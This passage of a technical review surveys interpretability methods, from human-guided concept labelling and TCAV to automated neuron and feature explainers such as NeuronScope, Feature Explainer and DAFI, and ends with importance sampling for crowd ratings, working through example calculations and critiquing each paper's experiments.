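Adding the new view would reduce the loss most, by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, but the program checks the side view first because that reduces the loss more for the time people spend. Like the question-answering system, this one tends to postpone rare appearances, because a rare pose makes up a small share of the images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that finding infrequent poses remains difficult.

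When the program checks parts, it selects images in which the unnamed parts fit well but the named parts fit badly. This is more informative than a low score alone, because blur or poor light should worsen the fit of both kinds of part. A good fit for the unnamed parts therefore suggests that the object is clearly visible in a familiar pose and that the named parts are the problem.

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues collected up to 1,000 images for each of ten search terms, including "crab", "frog" and "bulldozer". They counted an object as explained if the graph placed more than two-thirds of its parts correctly, with an IoU above 0.5. With 125 part boxes, the graph explained 22.4% of the objects in the test images, compared with 17.9% for an older part model trained on 4,258 boxes.

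Counting only boxes understates the labelling work the method needed. The finished graph has 27 poses, and by the system's own weights, labelling a first example for all 27 poses takes as much work as drawing 270 boxes. The paper's figure for total work includes the yes-or-no judgements but leaves out these examples. Even with them, the total would be far below 4,258 boxes, so the method did save work. But the graph failed to explain more than three-quarters of the objects.

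A second graph, tested on PASCAL photographs, gave mixed results. The table compares the percentage of parts this graph located correctly on left-facing objects with the best competing result in the paper.

| Object | Boxes | Graph | Boxes for the best other method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 9 | 60.6 | 228 | 58.7 |
| Motorbike | 9 | 57.9 | 30 | 57.9 |
| Bus | 54 | 36.7 | 98 | 30.0 |
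| Aeroplane | 24 | 13.9 | 186 | 14.9 |
| Horse | 46 | 24.6 | 208 | 44.4 |

The saving is largest for bicycles, which are rigid and keep their parts in nearly the same arrangement. On horses, which bend, a neural detector with 208 boxes did much better. The experiments do not include a version that asks the same types of question in a fixed order, or one that ignores cost, so it is unclear how much the selection rule contributes and how much comes from the large supply of unlabelled web images.

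Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) later tested the principle more directly in *Beyond Labels*. They let people rank several items or pick out an example instead of labelling one item at a time. Their method chooses each request by how much information it should yield for its annotation cost. On a task that classifies words by sentiment, it reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with active learning that asks only for labels.

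### Concepts defined by examples

In both 2017 systems, the person first names a part or category, and the program determines most of what follows. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) lets users test any concept they can illustrate, even one the network was never given as a label. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things. In some experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough.

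The method runs these images and a set of random ones through the network and records the activations in one layer. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. A CAV represents a concept as a weighted combination of many units, so no single unit has to respond to stripes.

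To find out whether the network uses the concept, Kim and colleagues calculate how the score for a class would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the CAV. For an image x, with h for the class score as a function of the layer's activations and v for the CAV, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

The result of the whole test, called the TCAV score, is the fraction of the class's images for which S is positive.

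For example, suppose a layer has two units and the CAV for stripes is (0.8, 0.6). In one photograph of a zebra, slightly increasing the first activation raises the zebra score by 0.5 per unit of change, and slightly increasing the second lowers it by 0.2 per unit. The sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28, so moving the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If the sensitivity is positive for 8 of 10 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. A TCAV score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

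Any collection of images, even a meaningless one, produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random images, and accept the result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. The examples can also contain more than the user intended. When the researchers used a CAV for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO examples.

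TCAV scores can vary considerably between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The TCAV score may not stabilise in the same way, because it counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, and a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of sensitivities near zero. They recommend averaging the scores from several runs of moderate size. They also cite earlier findings that a concept's direction can vary with the layer and the example images.

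Collecting the examples takes work, and a user may not know which concepts to try. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduces ACE, a method that finds candidate concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping those with similar activations. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) is a tool based on ACE. By default, it takes 50 images of a class, cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, and sorts the segments into ten groups. However, segments with similar activations may have nothing in common that people would recognise.

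### Naming a concept and correcting its detector

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, present ConceptExtract, a system in which a person defines a concept and a program finds more examples of it. It works on a network that is already trained, unlike concept bottleneck models, whose predictions have to pass through a set of named concepts.

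The program cuts images into patches, records each patch's activations in one layer, and arranges the patches on a screen so that similar ones are close together. Colours can show where the network made mistakes. The user looks for a recurring property, names it, and marks a few patches that show it and an equal number that do not. A two-layer classifier learns from these marks and gives every patch a confidence score between 0 (concept absent) and 1 (concept present). One round of training takes about 50 seconds, after which the user can label more patches and train again. The weights of the network under study do not change.

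Ordinary active learning would next ask about patches scoring near 0.5. ConceptExtract instead encourages the user to look for confident mistakes, such as a patch of tiled roof that scores 0.95 for "stripes on a tiger", because a program can find uncertain patches from their scores but only a person can tell that a confident score is wrong. Errors among the 50 highest-scoring patches also do the most damage, since the later analysis relies on those patches. This approach addresses a weakness of the question-answering system, which rarely asks about photographs it scores highly.

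Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on a network that detects lost cargo on roads, using two concepts already labelled in the data: "standard objects" and "bobby cars", toy cars that children ride. A user chose patches in four stages, marking 10, 4, 4 and 4 as containing the concept and the same numbers as lacking it, for a total of 44. Standard active learning used the same classifier, stages and numbers but selected the patches whose classification was most uncertain. Training on all the labelled patches at once gave an upper bound.

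The user's choices gave higher precision on both concepts. Even a version with two positive and two negative patches per stage, 16 in total, did better than standard active learning with 44. For standard objects, the full version used about 3% of the data, and 80% of its 100 highest-scoring patches were correct. For Bobby cars, which were harder, the classifier came close to the upper bound with 7% of the positive examples, but even the upper bound had a precision below 0.5 beyond the top 50 patches.

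The paper's introduction also claims an advantage over random labelling, but the reported experiments include no random baseline. In the comparison with standard active learning, the user could draw a rectangle around the part of a patch that showed the concept, while the baseline received whole patches. Some of the gain may therefore come from more precise labels rather than better-chosen ones. Letting the user crop the patches that the baseline selected would have been an easy way to separate the two effects.

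The poor upper bound for bobby cars suggested that the network was the problem. When Zhao and colleagues replaced its activations with those of VGG-16, precision in the top 50 rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 for bobby cars and from about 0.5 to 0.9 for dogs. The cargo network had learned only to separate cargo, road and background, a task with little need to distinguish a toy car from a dog. If a concept stays hard to learn even with all the labels, the network may not represent it well. Success is less informative because a classifier may find a concept in the activations even if the network never uses that concept, so the system also calculates TCAV scores.

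In one example, the user followed the colours marking mistakes to lost cargo lying in the shadow of a tree. The user defined the concept "shadow", and the network was less accurate on images that contained it. Such images could also have been harder for some other reason, so Zhao and colleagues added artificial shadows to the training images and trained the network further. The IoU rose from 50.6% to 53.1% for lost cargo and from 75.8% to 83.6% for the road. A second network improved from 57.4% to 58.6% on cargo and not at all on the road. The shadows seem to have been part of the problem, though the gains for cargo were modest.

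### Who notices the gap

These systems divide the initiative differently between the person and the program, which affects the gaps they are likely to miss.

| System | Who chooses the concept | Who chooses what to examine | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | The person, by naming a part | The person picks three photographs and the program shows its patterns on them | Appearances missing from those photographs |
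| Cost-sensitive questions | The person, by naming categories and parts | Mostly the program | Rare poses |
| ConceptExtract | The user | The user, from a display that the program arranges | Concepts that nobody thinks of |

A program that chooses the images can reveal a gap that the person did not suspect, such as the sheep seen from behind. But it can find only problems that its vocabulary can describe, so a system limited to questions about the position of the head cannot identify shadows as the problem.

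A user who chooses the concept gets the one that matters for the task but may overlook others. If nobody thinks of wet roads, ConceptExtract will not test them. The display might also miss a rare kind of failure, since in the road example it held only 2,533 of more than four million patches. Zhao and colleagues have not determined which features of the interface help people most, and the only outside opinion they report on this example comes from one expert who watched a demonstration.

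*Agile Deliberation* (2025) gives the user and the system more equal roles. The user starts with a loosely defined concept such as "healthy food", and the system breaks it down into narrower ones. The system then looks for cases the user had not considered by finding images that the current definition leaves ambiguous. The user decides what the concept should mean, and the system revises the definition from the user's answers.

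ConceptExtract could do something similar for a network's mistakes. Its filters already let a user select patches by the network's accuracy and by the confidence score for each concept defined so far. Selecting patches where the network is inaccurate and every concept's score is low would find the mistakes that no concept accounts for, and the program could show these first. Zhao and colleagues do not describe using the filters this way.

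## Automated explainers that look for their own failures (2022–2026)

The systems described so far need a person's help with every explanation. This is practical for one object part or one concept, but not for every unit in a large model. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) counted 352,256 neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a language model that also accepts images. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 5,900 hours to describe them all. Since 2022, researchers have built automated explainers, programs that write explanations without anyone labelling each unit. The most recent ones also test and revise their explanations.

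### From human descriptions to generated ones

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which learns from human examples how to describe a unit. Its developers took about 20,000 units from seven image networks and collected the 15 images that activated each unit most, marking the active regions. For each unit, three people described what those regions had in common, which gave about 60,000 descriptions.

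Two models learned from these descriptions. One estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would use description d for a set of regions E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. For a new unit, MILAN generates 50 candidate descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d|E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The second term favours descriptions that people rarely use, because vague ones would otherwise tend to score highest. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' faces, and the probability that people would describe it as "animals" is 0.10, compared with 0.08 for "dog faces". For units in general, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001. "Animals" then scores −1.70 and "dog faces" scores −1.14, so MILAN picks "dog faces" despite its slightly lower probability for this unit.

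MILAN matched human descriptions better than Network Dissection did on networks whose descriptions were not in its training data, scoring 0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.21 to 0.25. It still made mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such explanations, points out that MILAN's dependence on its collection of human descriptions limits its use on other tasks.

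*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does not use such a collection. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, which can measure how well any phrase fits any image. The method scores 20,000 common English words against every image in an unlabelled collection and records the unit's average activation on each image. It then labels the unit with the word whose scores across the images best match the activations. The matching rule gives most weight to the images that activate the unit strongly, because simpler rules worked poorly.

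CLIP-Dissect labelled every unit in five layers of a network in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the final layer of a scene-recognition network, where each unit's correct label is the name of its class. For the 267 units whose class names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact name 58% of the time, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. This is an easy case because each unit is trained to match a named class. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen units, the descriptions were a good match for an average of 65.5% of the units.

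Later systems had language models write the descriptions. Describe-and-Dissect, a method for image networks, captions a unit's top-activating images and has a language model identify what the captions share. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the inputs that most activated each LLaVA neuron, along with their activations, and asked it what the neuron responds to. They drew these inputs from the top 50 of about 23,000 image-text pairs, roughly 0.2% of the collection.

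### What the strongest activations hide

All these methods rely mainly on a unit's strongest activations. MILAN, for example, described one unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes but missed the cupcakes. The paper doesn't give the activations, but an invented unit of the same kind shows how this can happen. Suppose a collection has 1,000 images:

| Images | Number | Activation | Number among the top 15 |
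|---|---|---|---|
| Dog faces | 20 | 8 to 10 | 15 |
| Cupcakes | 30 | 5 to 7 | 0 |
| Everything else | 950 | below 1 | 0 |

As with the black cats in the first example, the top 15 images lead to a description that is too narrow, "dog faces". If activations above 1 count as active, the description's precision is 20/20 = 1 and its recall is 20/50 = 0.4. The unit responds to more cupcakes than dogs, and the description misses all the cupcakes. The top 25 images would include some cupcakes, but if the collection had 200 dogs instead of 20, the top 25 would also show only dogs.

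A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, and an explanation of it may miss some of them. One way to find the missing concepts is to test the explanation on new inputs. Several systems do this with an agent, a program in which a language model decides which step to take next. MAIA (2024) is an agent for image networks. According to *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), MAIA creates new images and selects existing ones to find out what a unit responds to and where a network fails.

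### Splitting a description into conditions

NeuronScope, which Liu and colleagues released in January 2026, explains neurons in language models. It assumes that a neuron may respond to several concepts and looks for a separate description of each, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and writes a broad description that keeps every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits this description into separate conditions, each a complete sentence such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'".
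3. The program groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps the most typical one from each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each remaining condition in up to five rounds, proposing eight versions per round, and the program keeps the version with the best score.

To score a condition, another language model reads it and predicts the neuron's activations on texts set aside for testing. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no relationship.

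Liu and colleagues tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The table gives the range of averages across the layers.

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

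Rewriting improved the average score in every layer, by 0.05 to 0.10. Some of this gain may be luck, because the program keeps the best of up to 40 versions and the paper does not describe a separate set of texts for the final scores. The only scored baseline is NeuronScope without the rewriting step, so the experiment does not test whether splitting the description helps.

Liu and colleagues measure how much of a neuron's behaviour they have covered by counting its descriptions, which can be misleading. For example, one neuron responds to the names of certain American university towns, such as Corvallis and Rolla. NeuronScope gives it three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Each is broader than the one before, so all three describe the same concept at different levels of detail.

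Splitting can also lose a concept. The first raw description of another neuron is about words such as "calculate" and "compute". The program splits this neuron's raw descriptions into 16 conditions, then reduces them to six. None of the six mentions calculation, while three concern the symbol "#" or the start of a code comment. The paper does not explain why calculation disappeared.

NeuronScope also starts from texts with high activations. It can separate dogs from cupcakes if both appear in those texts, but splitting cannot recover a concept missing from them.

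### Testing rival explanations

In May 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, presented Feature Explainer, an agent that writes its own test inputs. They applied it mainly to sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2, a family of small language models from Google. The agent works in a loop:

1. It starts with one or more rival explanations, which can come from a user, an earlier explainer or the top-activating texts.
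2. For each explanation, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not.
3. It runs all 24 through the network and records the feature's activations.
4. It gives each explanation seven scores, ranks the rivals on each score and averages the ranks.
5. It looks at the weakest scores, writes new explanations that address them and repeats the test.

If several explanations with different meanings do about equally well at the end, the agent reports them all and marks the feature as polysemantic. For one feature, it kept both "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research.

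The seven scores come from three sources.

| Score | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the explanation helps to tell activating texts from others | Language model |
| Fuzzing | Whether words highlighted at random in activating texts fit the explanation | Language model |
| Surprisal | How much better activating texts fit the explanation than others do | Language model |
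| Judge | How well the explanation captures the pattern in the top-activating texts | Language model |
| Embedding | Whether the explanation is closer in meaning to activating texts than to others | Model of sentence meaning |
| p-value | Whether activations are reliably higher on one group of texts | Activations |
| Cohen's d | The difference between the average activations, in standard deviations | Activations |

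As the paper defines it, the fuzzing score wrongly favors vague explanations. An explanation that names a specific word gets a low score because words highlighted at random usually don't fit it, while an explanation that fits almost any word scores higher.

The scores diverged widely for one feature. Its original explanation mentioned knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology. After revision, the agent had four explanations, all about informal French in discussions of technology. Each had a perfect detection score, but their values of Cohen's d were 2.24, 2.53, −0.72 and 1.39. The negative value means that the feature was less active, on average, on the texts that should have activated it than on the others. Since the four explanations mean nearly the same thing, much of the variation probably comes from the particular texts the agent wrote. Twelve texts of each kind therefore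 seem too few to rank such similar explanations.

To evaluate the loop, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had a language model explain each feature once from its top-activating texts, then revise the explanation up to four times. The table shows how often each version ranked first in the largest run for each model.

| Language model | Features | Original | First revision | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
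| GPT-4o mini | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |

The paper combines the four revisions and reports that a revised explanation beat the original for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini and 83.3% with Claude. The GPT-4o mini and Gemini figures are averages over two layers. The paper presents this as a consistent improvement, but the original competes against up to four revisions, so a revision could win often without being better. If all five explanations were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would win 80% of the time. If the four revisions were near-copies of each other, a revision would win closer to 50% of the time.

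With Gemini and Claude, the wins are spread almost evenly over the five versions, as we would expect if revision made no difference. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than any single revision. The results therefore do not show that the loop helps. A fairer test would have compared the original with the final revision alone, or the best of four revisions with the best of four fresh explanations.

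A smaller test gives more direct evidence that the agent's explanations can predict activations. For 14 neurons from a model designed to be easy to interpret, predictions based on the explanations were correct for an average of 75% of the test texts, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The loop might not find the cupcakes in the earlier example. If the explanation is "dog faces", the 12 positives will be pictures of dogs, and sensible controls would be wolves, cats or teddy bears. All 24 predictions might be correct, because nobody would choose a cupcake as a control for dogs. Testing a rival explanation that mentions food would expose the gap, but something has to suggest that explanation first.

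### Testing what a feature does to the output

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that also explains sparse-autoencoder features. DAFI examines what activates a feature, how the feature changes the model's output, and how the two are related. In the paper's introductory example, a feature activates on words about cats, and amplifying it makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely to come next. Neither "cats" nor "affectionate words" describes both the feature's input and its output.

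DAFI's input score resembles Feature Explainer's test. A language model writes texts that should activate the feature and texts about neighbouring concepts that should not. DAFI measures the share of each group that behaves as predicted and combines the two shares in a harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. The paper calls the first share "activation coverage", but it is closer to precision, because it tests whether inputs that fit the explanation activate the feature. The second share can reveal activating inputs that the explanation misses, but only among neighbouring concepts.

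For the output score, DAFI amplifies the feature in a text that activates it and records which tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, become more or less likely to come next. A language model then decides which of these tokens fit the explanation:

output score = (increases that fit − decreases that fit) / (all increases)

Suppose amplifying the cat feature raises the model's scores for "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "small" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. The explanation "affectionate words" fits the first two and scores 5/6 = 0.83. "Words describing animals" fits all four and scores (6 − 1.5)/6 = 0.75. It scores lower because covering "fierce" subtracts more than covering "small" adds.

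For the third score, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the proposed link between input and output. The agent revises whichever part fails, for up to ten rounds, and keeps the best version.

Liu and colleagues tested DAFI on features of Gemma-2-2B. They compared its input explanations with those of SAGE, an earlier agent, and its output explanations with those of Token Change, which describes a feature once, based on the tokens that become more likely. They also gave the whole task to Claude Code, a general programming agent, with and without a budget limit.

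| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Link (1–5) | Million tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | – | 0.80 |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8% | – | 0.005 |
| Claude Code, limited | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.08 |
| Claude Code, unlimited | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.30 |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.76 |

DAFI clearly works better than a single attempt by these measures, and it costs far less than Claude Code. But DAFI revises its explanations to raise these scores and reports the best version, while Token Change gets one attempt and no feedback. On the full set of 250 features, DAFI's first explanations had an average output score of 32.5%, not far above Token Change. Most of DAFI's advantage on this score therefore seems to come from using the score as feedback for revisions.

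The output tests did show, as activations alone could not, that an accurate description of what activates a feature can still give a poor idea of what the feature does. For 215 of the 250 features, both the input and the output explanation met the paper's thresholds, and in 70.7% of these cases the two had different meanings. One feature responds to mentions of tourism and promotes the names of destinations, such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", with no obvious connection.

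### Searching the whole vocabulary

DAFI can also look for coverage failures without guessing a neighbouring concept, by running each of the model's roughly 256,000 tokens through the network, one at a time, to see which ones activate the feature. This works for language models because their vocabulary is finite, but there is no equivalent list of all possible images.

Neuronpedia, a public website that lists activating texts for many features, had 45 examples for one feature, most of them centred on the English word "the". The scan found 22 tokens that activated the feature but were missing from those examples. The strongest was "InThe", followed by "inthe" and Italian words such as "nei" and "nella", which also mean "in the". The scan also found related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew.

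Testing single tokens misses features that depend on context. Another feature did not respond to any token on its own, but when the agent put "Despite" before each one, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". The agent had to choose the word "Despite", so this part of the search still depended on its guess.

In a comparison on 100 features, explanations that started from the scan ended with a lower input score than those that started from Neuronpedia's examples (88.5% against 91.4%). But the score may not fully reflect the benefit of finding missing triggers. For the "in the" feature, the agent's most specific explanation was Italian words such as "nella". It scored 100% on both halves of the input test, even though it leaves out "InThe", the strongest trigger the scan had found, which was already in the agent's records.

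### Asking the network or asking a person

These agents query the network instead of asking a person. This is clearly better for the question "does this input activate the unit?", because the activation is exact, anyone can check it, and the program can test hundreds of thousands of inputs. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report an average cost of $0.0061 per feature with GPT-4o mini, or about $6 for 1,000 features. No project could afford to pay people to test so many explanations.

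People are also an imperfect standard. MILAN's annotators saw only 15 images per unit, so they could have missed the same cupcakes MILAN missed. Liu and colleagues had two researchers classify the relation between input and output for 40 of DAFI's features, and the two agreed on only 70%. Agents at least look for counterexamples routinely, which a person describing a page of images may not do.

But every test also requires deciding whether the input fits the explanation, which can't be determined from the network's activations. For example, an agent might explain a feature as "legal citations" and write test texts with patent numbers, because the language model classifies these as legal citations. If the feature responds to them, the explanation passes. A reader who takes "legal citations" to mean references to court cases will then expect the wrong activations, and the score won't reflect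 this misunderstanding.

The problem is worse when the same model writes and scores the explanations. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o both to explain LLaVA's responses to text and to predict its activations from those explanations. If a neuron responds to long words, GPT-4o might describe it as responding to formal language, then predict high activations on long words because it treats them as formal. The predictions would be good, but the explanation would be misleading. For responses to images, Xu and colleagues predicted activations with a separate segmentation model, so the explanation and the predictions are less likely to share such an error.

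DAFI uses one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both to write explanations and to judge them. Liu and colleagues checked its judgements with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which agreed on whether the explanation passed in 87.1% of cases for the output score and 80.4% for the link between input and output. The two researchers who classified the features also rated the proposed links without seeing the scores, and agreed with the judge on whether the link passed for 95% and 92.5% of the features. These results are reassuring about the judge's consistency, but both researchers co-wrote the paper, and rating an explanation's plausibility would not reveal a trigger the agent never found.

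The agents mostly make explanations narrower, whereas the 2017 question-answering system mostly corrects recall errors. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that their loop mainly fixes labels that are too broad or lack a condition. DAFI's instructions are to narrow the explanation if the predicted positives fail, and to add exclusions if texts about neighbouring concepts activate the feature. The second instruction is strange, because a text that activates the feature without fitting the explanation is a coverage failure, which would normally call for a broader explanation.

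A person could help here by answering very few questions. The agent could collect the inputs that activate a unit but do not fit its current explanation, group similar ones, and ask about one from each group. It could also ask about cases where two judging models disagree, which happened for about a fifth of DAFI's judgements on the link between input and output. For the "in the" feature, the agent could ask a single question, whether "InThe" and "nella" express the same concept. If the person says yes, the agent could replace "Italian words such as 'nella'" with "ways of writing 'in the' as one word, in several languages", and test the new explanation on the network.

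## Choosing which inputs human raters should judge (2025)

People can also judge the descriptions that automated explainers write. The usual check shows them only top-activating images, so it measures only recall.

To tell whether a description is too generic, raters also have to see images that do not activate the unit. A typical collection has tens of thousands of these, and most are not very informative.

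### Which scores fall when an explanation gets worse

Before collecting any ratings, one has to decide what to calculate from them. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores by deliberately damaging correct explanations and checking whether each score fell. For this purpose, an explanation is a list of labels, with a 1 for every input it fits and a 0 for every other input. There are two tests:

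- The Missing Labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with a probability of one half, which makes the explanation too specific.
- The Extra Labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which makes the explanation too generic.

A drop in a score counted only if it was more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in both tests. The researchers ran the tests on real units from image and language networks, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows how often some of the scores fell.

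| Score | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, simulated | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 60% | 70.4% | 69.7% | no |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 60% | 99.3% | 100% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | yes |
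| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 100% | 60.3% | 43.6% | no |

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a unit activates on 5 of 10,000 inputs and the explanation fits exactly those five. Adding five wrong labels lowers accuracy, the share of inputs on which unit and explanation agree, only from 1 to 0.9995, but it lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5.

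The difference in average activation compares inputs that fit the explanation with inputs that don't. If the explanation loses half its labels, the inputs it still fits have the same average as before, and the few it lost barely change the average of the inputs that don't fit, so the difference hardly changes. Cohen's d, one of the scores in Feature Explainer, uses the same difference and may share this weakness.

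The last row of the table is for a shortcut often used with language models, which takes half the test inputs from the strongest activations and half at random. Here, 25 inputs came from the top 0.2% and 25 from the whole collection. If 10,000 inputs have five wrong labels, a random sample of 25 will almost never include one. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons could score highly despite the low precision and recall that Huang and colleagues found.

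They also warn against relying only on inputs generated from the explanation, because these cannot reveal what the explanation leaves out. The agents that write their own test texts have the same problem.

Five scores passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The tests only rule out bad scores, so the researchers also checked how well each score separated right from wrong explanations for units whose concept they knew, such as those in a network's final layer. Correlation did best at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall. One likely reason is that correlation uses the full range of activations, whereas IoU needs a threshold for what counts as active.

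### Why a random sample is not enough

The crowd study that followed in 2025 therefore set out to estimate correlations. Its newest version is *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026). For n images, the correlation between a unit's activations and a concept is

ρ = (1/n) Σ āᵢ · c̄ᵢ

Here āᵢ is the unit's activation on image i, minus the average activation and divided by the standard deviation. c̄ᵢ is the concept label for image i, standardized in the same way. Before standardization, the label is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The activations are easy to compute, but people have to provide the labels.

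In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 images, a unit activates on ten of them, always with an activation of 1. Ten images contain the concept "goat", and eight images are in both groups.

| Images | Number | Product ā · c̄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active, goat present | 8 | 99 | 792 |
| Only one of the two | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| Neither | 988 | 0.01 | 10 |

The total is 798, so the correlation is 0.798, and nearly all of it comes from eight images. A random sample of 20 will miss all eight about 85% of the time, and the estimate will then be close to zero. If the sample includes one of them, that image alone adds 99/20, or about 5, to the estimate, even though a correlation can't exceed 1. The estimate is right on average, but in any single study it will be far from 0.798.

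Real concepts can be even rarer. The crowd study used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so a typical class appears in 50 images. A random sample of 180 images would contain no images of that class about 84% of the time.

### Sampling where the answer matters

Importance sampling draws informative images more often and then gives them less weight. If the program draws image i with probability qᵢ instead of 1/n, it multiplies that image's product by (1/n)/qᵢ. The average over all possible draws is then

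Σ qᵢ · āᵢ c̄ᵢ · (1/n)/qᵢ = (1/n) Σ āᵢ c̄ᵢ = ρ

The probabilities cancel, so any q gives the right answer on average, as long as every image with a non-zero product can be selected.

The best choice is the one that makes single estimates vary least. The variance of one draw is the average of the squared weighted products, minus ρ². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average size, which here is (1/n) Σ |āᵢ c̄ᵢ| whatever the choice of q. The two are equal only if every weighted product has the same size, which requires

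qᵢ ∝ |āᵢ · c̄ᵢ|

This formula needs the labels that the study is supposed to collect, so *Beyond Top Activations* uses estimates from SigLIP instead, a model that, like CLIP, measures how well a phrase fits an image. The program chooses an image by this rule 80% of the time and completely at random the other 20%, so that even images that SigLIP scores as irrelevant can come up.

In the goat example, with perfect estimates from SigLIP, the draws would look like this:

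| Images | Share of random draws | Share of guided draws | Weighted product in a guided draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active, goat present | 0.8% | 79% | 1.01 |
| Only one of the two | 0.4% | 0.5% | −0.84 |
| Neither | 98.8% | 21% | 0.05 |

About 16 of 20 guided draws now show a goat that activates the unit. The average is still 0.798, but the standard error is 0.09 instead of 2.0.

The weights also correct for SigLIP's mistakes, though only on average. Suppose SigLIP overlooks the goat in two of the eight images. The program will draw each of these about once in 800 draws, and each will then count for about 79. In a sample of 180, neither comes up about 64% of the time, and the estimate is about 0.60. In the remaining samples, it is usually above 1. Most studies of this unit would therefore underrate the explanation, even though the method has no bias in the statistical sense. (The example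 treats the average and standard deviation of the labels as known. In practice they also have to come from the sample, which changes the exact numbers.)

The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* measures how much the accuracy of the scores depends on SigLIP by simulating samples of 180 images for all 2,048 units in one layer of ResNet-50, an image network. For the 1,059 units whose concepts SigLIP recognises almost perfectly, guided sampling reduced the average error from 68% of the correlation to 9%. For the 217 units where SigLIP did little better than chance, the average error was 27% with or without guidance. Poor guidance therefore did not increase the average error, but guided sampling gives much more reliable scores for concepts that SigLIP recognises well.

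The program can also ignore the concept and sample images using activations alone, drawing them in proportion to ā². The error is then well below that of random sampling, though above that of sampling with SigLIP. This method would suit concepts that no available model can recognise.

### Pooling the raters

The other problem is that raters make mistakes, and a small error rate can swamp a rare concept. Suppose that 1% of images show a goat and that each rater is wrong 13% of the time. For 10,000 images, with three raters each, the votes would come out roughly as follows:

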